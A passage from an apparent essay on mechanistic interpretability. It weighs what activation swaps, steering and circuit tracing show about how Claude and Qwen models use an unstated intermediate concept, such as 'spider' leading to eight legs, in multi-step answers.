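In Machamer and colleagues' A → B → C, A is the description of the animal, B is "spider" and C is 8. The swap is good evidence that Claude represents B and that later parts of the network use it to produce C. Suppressing the J-space also reduces accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero. Together, these results suggest that such representations are often necessary as well as sufficient.

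The swap reveals very little about the activities that the arrows stand for. It doesn't show how Claude gets from webs to spiders, or which neurons and attention heads supply the number of legs. Nanda similarly distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from finding the algorithm that computes them. One preliminary result in Qwen may be a partial exception. On ambiguous sentences, the readout included Chinese tokens for phrases like "what does it mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun, which suggests that they represent something the model is about to do. But ablating them had little effect, so steering may have disrupted something else.

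Circuit tracing does try to show how each step causes the next, but it does so in a substitute model that may leave out steps. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, and both provide evidence that Claude models can answer a question using an unstated intermediate concept. The methods are not fully independent, because both come from the same company and some of the same researchers, and both depend on interventions that can push a model into an unnatural state.

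Knowing the intermediate concept and how many legs ants have is enough to predict that replacing "spider" with "ant" will change the answer to 6, without the arrows. But if a model wrongly answered that ants have eight legs, a researcher could use the lens to check whether it had identified the animal correctly, and would still have to find the part of the network that supplied the wrong number.
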